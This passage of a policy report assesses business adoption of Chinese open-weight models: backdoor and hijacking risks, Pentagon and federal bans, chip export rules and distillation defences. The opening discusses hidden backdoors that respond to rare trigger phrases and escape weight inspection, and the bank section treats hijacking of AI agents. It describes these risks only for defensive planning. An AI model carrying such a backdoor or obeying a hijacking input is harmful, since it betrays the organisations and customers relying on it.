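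Having a model's weights lets researchers run as many tests as they like, look for unusual patterns inside the model, and be sure that the developer won't change it overnight. They can do none of this with a closed American model, whose users have to trust the developer. But no known method can list everything a model will do from its weights, whereas an expert can read what each line of an ordinary program's source code does. The pattern that researchers linked to agreement with the Chinese government was active across a range of political questions, but a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase would leave far fewer traces.

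Planting a backdoor would also be a large risk for a Chinese developer. If anyone found one in Qwen or Kimi, Alibaba or Moonshot could lose most of its foreign business, and every copy of the weights would be permanent evidence. A backdoor in a widely used model therefore seems unlikely, but a company with valuable secrets can reasonably decide that the risk is still too high.

### A bank, a hospital and a software start-up

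A bank should rule out the Chinese developers' own APIs for customer data and use its own servers or a cloud host that it has already approved. After that, hijacking is the most practical concern. If each attack has a probability h of succeeding and the bank's agents meet m independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − h)ᵐ.

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. The bank should therefore require a person to approve payments, whether the model is Chinese or American. Backdoors also matter more at a bank than elsewhere, because banks are such attractive targets. A cautious bank could limit a Chinese model to sorting documents on machines with no internet connection, and the bank would still count towards Gartner's 50%.

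A hospital has the same reason to keep patient records away from the developers' APIs. It is more likely to get a Chinese model without noticing, inside software for taking notes or booking appointments, so it should first ask its suppliers which models their software uses. Political censorship hardly matters for summarising an English discharge letter, but it could matter for a chatbot that answers patients in Chinese.

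*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether mentioning core banking, health records or one of six other sensitive fields changed the security of the code that six models wrote, including R1 and Qwen3. Security tools flagged 14.0% of the programs written without such a mention and 11.4% of those written with one. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the results give banks and hospitals no clear reason to hide what they are from a coding model. The choice of model mattered more. The study did not test political wording.

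A software start-up can use a Chinese coding model with fairly little risk if it reviews the code as carefully as it would any other. Automatic scanners aren't enough. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran read 90 programs from categories in which the scanners had found nothing, and found real vulnerabilities in 24. The start-up's customers may be a larger problem. If it sells to banks and hospitals, they will ask which model is in the product, and it may choose an American one to avoid the question.

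## What laws and supply limits could change

In October 2026, an American company could still use a Chinese model and sell products based on it to other private companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), a newsletter article by CTB with Zhou Zhou, reports that Chinese models faced no general commercial ban. Congress and the government had taken or proposed two kinds of measures. Some limit who may use Chinese models, which can force a company to stop using one. Others limit the chips and American model outputs that Chinese developers use in training, which can delay future models or make them worse but can't remove the ones companies already have.

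### The Pentagon ban and the bills that would widen it

Congress has already passed one narrow ban. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or the related investment firm High Flyer. Contractors may not use it in performing Pentagon contracts. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and critical functions. For other Chinese developers, the Secretary only has to consider issuing guidance.

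Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026) would add ten developers by name: Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The Secretary would also have to issue guidance against AI from any other company based in China that he judges a risk to national security. Contractors would have 90 days after that guidance to stop using the AI it covers.

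The 90 days don't seem to apply to the ten named developers. Those developers would come under the existing ban on DeepSeek, whose deadline passed long ago, 30 days after the 2026 act became law. Read literally, the bill would therefore bar contractors from using Qwen or Kimi on Pentagon work from the day it became law, though the Pentagon might allow more time.

The bill also covers derivative models. A model is a derivative if its weights, parameters or "training outputs" come "in whole or in material part" from another model, whether through further training, compression, merging or distillation. Thomson Reuters' model and Harvey's Tenet would qualify. So would the version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, which is hard to classify under Gartner's wording. A company that makes or provides such derivatives would become a "covered artificial intelligence company", so the Secretary's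 guidance could extend to an American firm's AI.

The definition could even cover models intended as American alternatives. Nvidia has disclosed that it used text generated by Qwen and DeepSeek models to train some of its Nemotron models. The bill leaves open whether that text is a "material part" of a model.

The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) would cover the whole federal government. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced it on 1 October 2026. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, agencies would have to stop using and buying models from "foreign entities of concern", a legal category that doesn't depend on a list of company names. They would also have to remove such models from existing systems and could not buy software that relies on them. The bill makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The Office of Management and Budget would have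 60 days after enactment to write the detailed rules.

Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before to protest the war in Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's. Democrats were still trying to remove a measure on military technology cooperation with Israel from the defence bill on 12 November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

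Congress has finished its annual defence act every December for the last few years, so section 1651 could still become law within weeks. But the House and Senate have to agree on one text, and their negotiators could drop the section. The China FIREWALL Act is less likely to pass. There is no sign that it has advanced since October, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

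A similar attempt in 2025 ended in a much narrower law. The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025) describes a bill that would have barred federal agencies from buying or using AI from foreign adversaries, with a public list of models updated every 180 days. The defence act passed that December named only DeepSeek and High Flyer, and its ban covered only the Pentagon and its contractors.

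Two House committees have since called for more action. Their joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November, compares Chinese models to Huawei telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees cite this history as a reason to act quickly, but it is also a reason to doubt that Congress will do so while Chinese models are cheap and many American companies like them.

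The report's five groups of recommendations cover building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit copying, and working with allies on lasting rules. None of the five is a ban on commercial use. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a similarly mild bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

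### A software vendor with one federal customer

Suppose a company sells help-desk software to 500 organisations, including part of the Pentagon, and the software uses Qwen to sort incoming messages. Current law allows this, because the ban names only DeepSeek and High Flyer.

If section 1651 became law, the vendor would have to find every Chinese model involved in its Pentagon contract. Qwen would be easy to find, but a translation feature bought from another supplier might be harder to check, because that supplier could have trained its model on DeepSeek's outputs without saying so. The vendor would have to ask the supplier, and would probably want the answer written into their contract.

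The vendor would also have to check the tools its own staff use. Engineers who write code for the Pentagon's version probably couldn't use the model Cursor built on Kimi K2.5. The marketing department could keep making ads with Qwen-Image, because that work is unrelated to the contract. The vendor would therefore still count towards Gartner's 50%, even after removing every Chinese model from its Pentagon work.

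Section 1652 of the Senate bill would also require vendors to submit a list of the models in any product that uses AI before the Pentagon could award or renew a contract for it. The list would give each model's name, version, supplier, origin, licence and lineage, and vendors would have to be able to produce an updated one within 48 hours. These lists would be the best record yet of which models are built into products, but they would cover only military suppliers, and the Pentagon may well keep them private.

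If the customer were a civilian agency, section 1651 wouldn't apply. Under the China FIREWALL Act, however, the agency couldn't buy the software while it relied on Qwen. The vendor would have to replace Qwen in the agency's version or lose the customer.

The vendor could keep Qwen for the other 499 customers, but then it would have to test and maintain two versions. Suppose Qwen saves as much as GLM-5.3 does compared with GPT-6 Sol, which is $1,720 a month for the workload of a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens. If the vendor has n such workloads and the second version costs V a year, keeping both makes sense when

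12 × 1,720 × n > V,

ignoring the agency's own small share of the work. If V is $150,000, the vendor needs at least eight workloads. With fewer, it would do better to move everyone to an American model, provided that the agency's business is worth more than the lost savings. A rule that binds one customer could therefore remove a Chinese model from the software of 499 others. None of them would necessarily notice, but on a broad reading of the forecast they could all drop out of Gartner's count.

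### Bans on apps and rules for weights

American states began by banning the DeepSeek app from government devices. Texas did so in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed with similar bans in February. The orders applied to state agencies and employees, and did not stop private companies from opening DeepSeek accounts or running the model's weights on their own servers.

European authorities have mostly objected to what happens to users' data. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, saying DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring users' data to China. Neither action targeted the model weights. A German company that runs R1 in Frankfurt doesn't send DeepSeek any data, though it still has to follow the EU's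 privacy rules.

The EU's AI Act covers Chinese models but treats Chinese and American developers alike. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data and follow a copyright policy. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the other duties, unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level the largest Chinese models may well exceed. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, and in a serious case it can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. A withdrawal would affect cloud hosts and new customers far more than an app ban would.

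In February 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems and devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app over privacy. South Korea allowed downloads again in April. India's finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, but the country's technology minister announced plans to host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. A regional AI platform of the sort Gartner predicts could run on a Chinese model hosted locally in the same way.

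App bans probably have little direct effect on the forecast, because companies that want Chinese models for serious work can get them from a cloud host. The bans may have more effect indirectly, if cautious managers remember that several governments banned DeepSeek and don't distinguish between the app and the model.

### Rented chips

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers can get around this by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. American prosecutors are investigating whether the company broke export laws.

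On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, that requires overseas data centres serving companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo to identify who is using their chips. The data centres must also check who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers, so a Chinese developer can't simply rent through a subsidiary in Singapore.

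Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days, until 14 February 2027, to obtain the licences. Johnson describes the rule as covering data centres located in embargoed countries, but Tang's account and the passage Johnson quotes from the rule suggest that the customer's home country matters more than the location of the data centre.

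How well the rule works will depend on enforcement and diplomacy. Data centres lose revenue if they turn customers away, and the Commerce Department has to check their answers from thousands of miles away. On the day the rule came out, President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," he said, and suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to protect that relationship. Because officials can issue such a rule without the usual consultation, they could also soften it fairly easily in a trade deal.

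Congress could make the restrictions harder to reverse. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole in Advanced AI Chip* (2026), a press release from Gottheimer's office, announces another bill, which targets chip rentals from American cloud companies. The Senate's defence bill would write existing limits on chip exports into law, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Jim Banks's office. None of these bills would affect a company that already runs Kimi in an American data centre.

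### Distillation

American developers accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models on an industrial scale. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, is much cheaper than developing the same skills independently, and a model's written reasoning is particularly useful for it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had collected such outputs through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from.

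According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had made its models' reasoning harder to extract, introduced a system to detect bulk copying, and lowered the usage limits of suspicious accounts or closed them. It says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut the amount of extractable reasoning by 90% to 99%.

If the reduction applied equally to every account, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many accounts to collect the same amount of reasoning. That would be expensive, but the distiller could instead turn to another developer with weaker defences. Anthropic admits this problem and has asked other American developers and cloud companies to adopt similar measures. Its figures come from its own monitoring, so they exclude any copying it failed to detect.

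The defences can also harm ordinary customers. Anthropic puts the detection system's false-positive rate below 0.1%, so it could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million honest accounts it checked. A business that lost access to Claude this way might decide that it needs a second supplier, which is Gartner's argument for adding a Chinese model.

Some lawmakers want the government to punish distillation. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports on a draft bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models. The government would then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, or imposing sanctions under a 1977 law on economic emergencies.

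Sanctions under the 1977 law would affect companies that use the models much more than the Entity List would. The Entity List restricts what others may sell to a listed company, but does not forbid anyone to use its products. Zhipu is already on the list, yet Amazon sells access to its models and Harvey has trained versions of them. Sanctions can block payments, so if the government imposed them on Moonshot, American companies could not pay for its API and Amazon could not share its K3 revenue with Moonshot. Large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot to sell K3, so they would probably have to stop. Models that DeepSeek and Zhipu released under the MIT licence would be less exposed because nobody has to pay the developer to use them, though the legal position of a sanctioned company's weights is unclear.

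### How much Chinese developers would slow down

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* argues that these measures will hurt Chinese developers, who have long relied on rented American chips and the outputs of American models and are now losing access to both at once. If they can't get enough chips, they can train fewer and smaller models. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, has helped them make up for having less computing power, so restricting it removes the obvious workaround.

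A simple calculation shows how quickly the gap could grow. Suppose Chinese models are L₀ months behind and, once the measures take hold, improve at a fraction r of the American pace. After t months they will be

L₀ + (1 − r)t

months behind. If they start seven months behind and their progress halves, the gap will be ten months after half a year and thirteen after a full year. Halving their progress would be a severe effect, and three extra months would hardly matter for sorting emails or summarising invoices. It would matter more for long programming jobs, where Chinese models are already well behind.

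The measures are also unlikely to weaken new Chinese models much before the second half of 2027. Developers releasing models in spring 2027 will have done much of the training on chips they bought or rented in 2026, and they will still have any outputs from American models that they have already collected.

Export rules cannot delete model weights that are already public. Companies and hosts around the world have copies of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. A company that adopted K3 in 2026 could still be using it at the end of 2027, and would still count towards the forecast. But K3 would be 17 months old by then, and a company choosing its first cheap model would probably prefer something newer. If Chinese developers had nothing newer to offer, it might choose a small American model.

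FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter controls, says China is closing the gap through smuggling, remote access, distillation and making its own chips. The November rule and Anthropic's defences do nothing to limit China's chipmaking. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would release a new generation of AI chips every year, and Zhipu has already trained its image generator GLM-Image on Chinese chips.

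An image generator is a much easier test than a leading language model, and Huawei's announcement was only a plan. It is harder to tell whether Chinese factories can make enough good chips. Section 1248 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to report every year on whether China can produce them "at scale" to replace American ones, which suggests that Congress is still unsure. Senators have also proposed pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which would slow the factories. Chinese chips will probably reduce the effect of the November rule in 2027 but not eliminate it.

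A shortage of chips could affect prices sooner than quality, because developers need chips to answer customers' requests as well as to train models. DeepSeek more than quadrupled V4 Pro's output price at peak hours in August 2026, which may mean it was already short of capacity. Further increases would hurt companies that use the developers' own APIs much more than customers of Amazon or Fireworks, which run the same models on their own supply of chips. A shortage in China could therefore shift foreign customers from developers to hosts without reducing the number of companies that use Chinese models.

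### Whether China is closing its models

China could itself restrict the supply of open models. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that Beijing "has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models". No such restriction is known to have taken effect, and it would conflict with China's stated policy. The committee notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a state academy who recommend combining cheap exports with products that are hard to give up. If Beijing wants foreign companies to depend on Chinese models, it has a strong reason to keep releasing them, at least until they become so useful for military or cyber purposes that it would rather keep them at home.

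If Beijing limited only foreigners' use of Chinese APIs, cloud hosts could still offer any model whose weights were public. If it stopped developers from publishing weights, foreign hosts and companies that use their own servers could not get new models. Beijing could also allow publication after a delay of about six months. Companies that want a cheap model for simple work would barely notice the delay, but those that want the best open model would have more reason to use a non-Chinese one.

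So far, Chinese developers have tightened their licence terms more than they have held back models. Zhipu and Moonshot still publish the weights of their leading models, though GLM-5.3's came some weeks late and K3's carry a stricter licence than Kimi K2's. The House committees describe the new licences as the start of a "monetization phase". That seems fair, but a developer that wants a share of Amazon's revenue needs Amazon to keep selling its models. In 2027, developers are more likely to charge for more of their best models than to withhold them, and the smaller ones will probably remain free.

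### What could change adoption in 2027

Section 1651 could take effect the soonest of the proposed limits on use. If it became law at the end of December, the ban on Pentagon contractors' use of models from the ten named developers could apply at once. If the Secretary issued guidance on other developers a month later, the ban on their models would begin around the end of April. The China FIREWALL Act would take longer even if Congress passed it before the session ended, because the rules for agencies would be due around the start of March and the agencies would then need time to find and remove the models. If its sponsors have to reintroduce the bill, it may not affect purchases until late 2027 or 2028.

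Even a strict federal ban would leave most of the world's companies free to choose. If a share g of all the companies Gartner counts gave up Chinese models altogether because of American procurement rules, the share of the rest that would need one for the total to reach half is

0.5 / (1 − g).

If g is 10%, that is about 56%. A loss on that scale is unlikely, because the rules wouldn't stop a contractor from using Qwen in work unrelated to the government. The larger effect would come from suppliers that, like the help-desk vendor, removed a Chinese model for all their customers to keep one federal customer.

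Bills that never pass could also have some effect. CTB with Zhou Zhou expects American firms that serve federal agencies or regulated industries to become more cautious about Chinese models. If a vendor choosing a model for three years sees a 30% chance that a ban will force it to switch, and switching would cost $200,000, the expected cost is $60,000. With a single workload of the size described earlier, a Chinese model would save the vendor about $62,000 over three years if no ban came, so the risk would cancel almost the whole benefit. With ten workloads, the saving would be about $619,000, and the vendor would probably accept the risk. The threat of a ban therefore discourages light users most, and because Gartner's forecast counts companies, it depends on a great many light users adopting Chinese models.

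Sanctions would be the fastest measure, because the president can impose them under the 1977 law without waiting for Congress. They could cut off payments to a developer within days and force cloud hosts to withdraw models that thousands of companies use. No Chinese open-weight developer had faced such sanctions over distillation by October 2026, and Trump's wish for good relations with Xi makes them unlikely soon. If those relations broke down in 2027, companies that depend on Moonshot's API or on K3 through an American host would have the least time to adjust.
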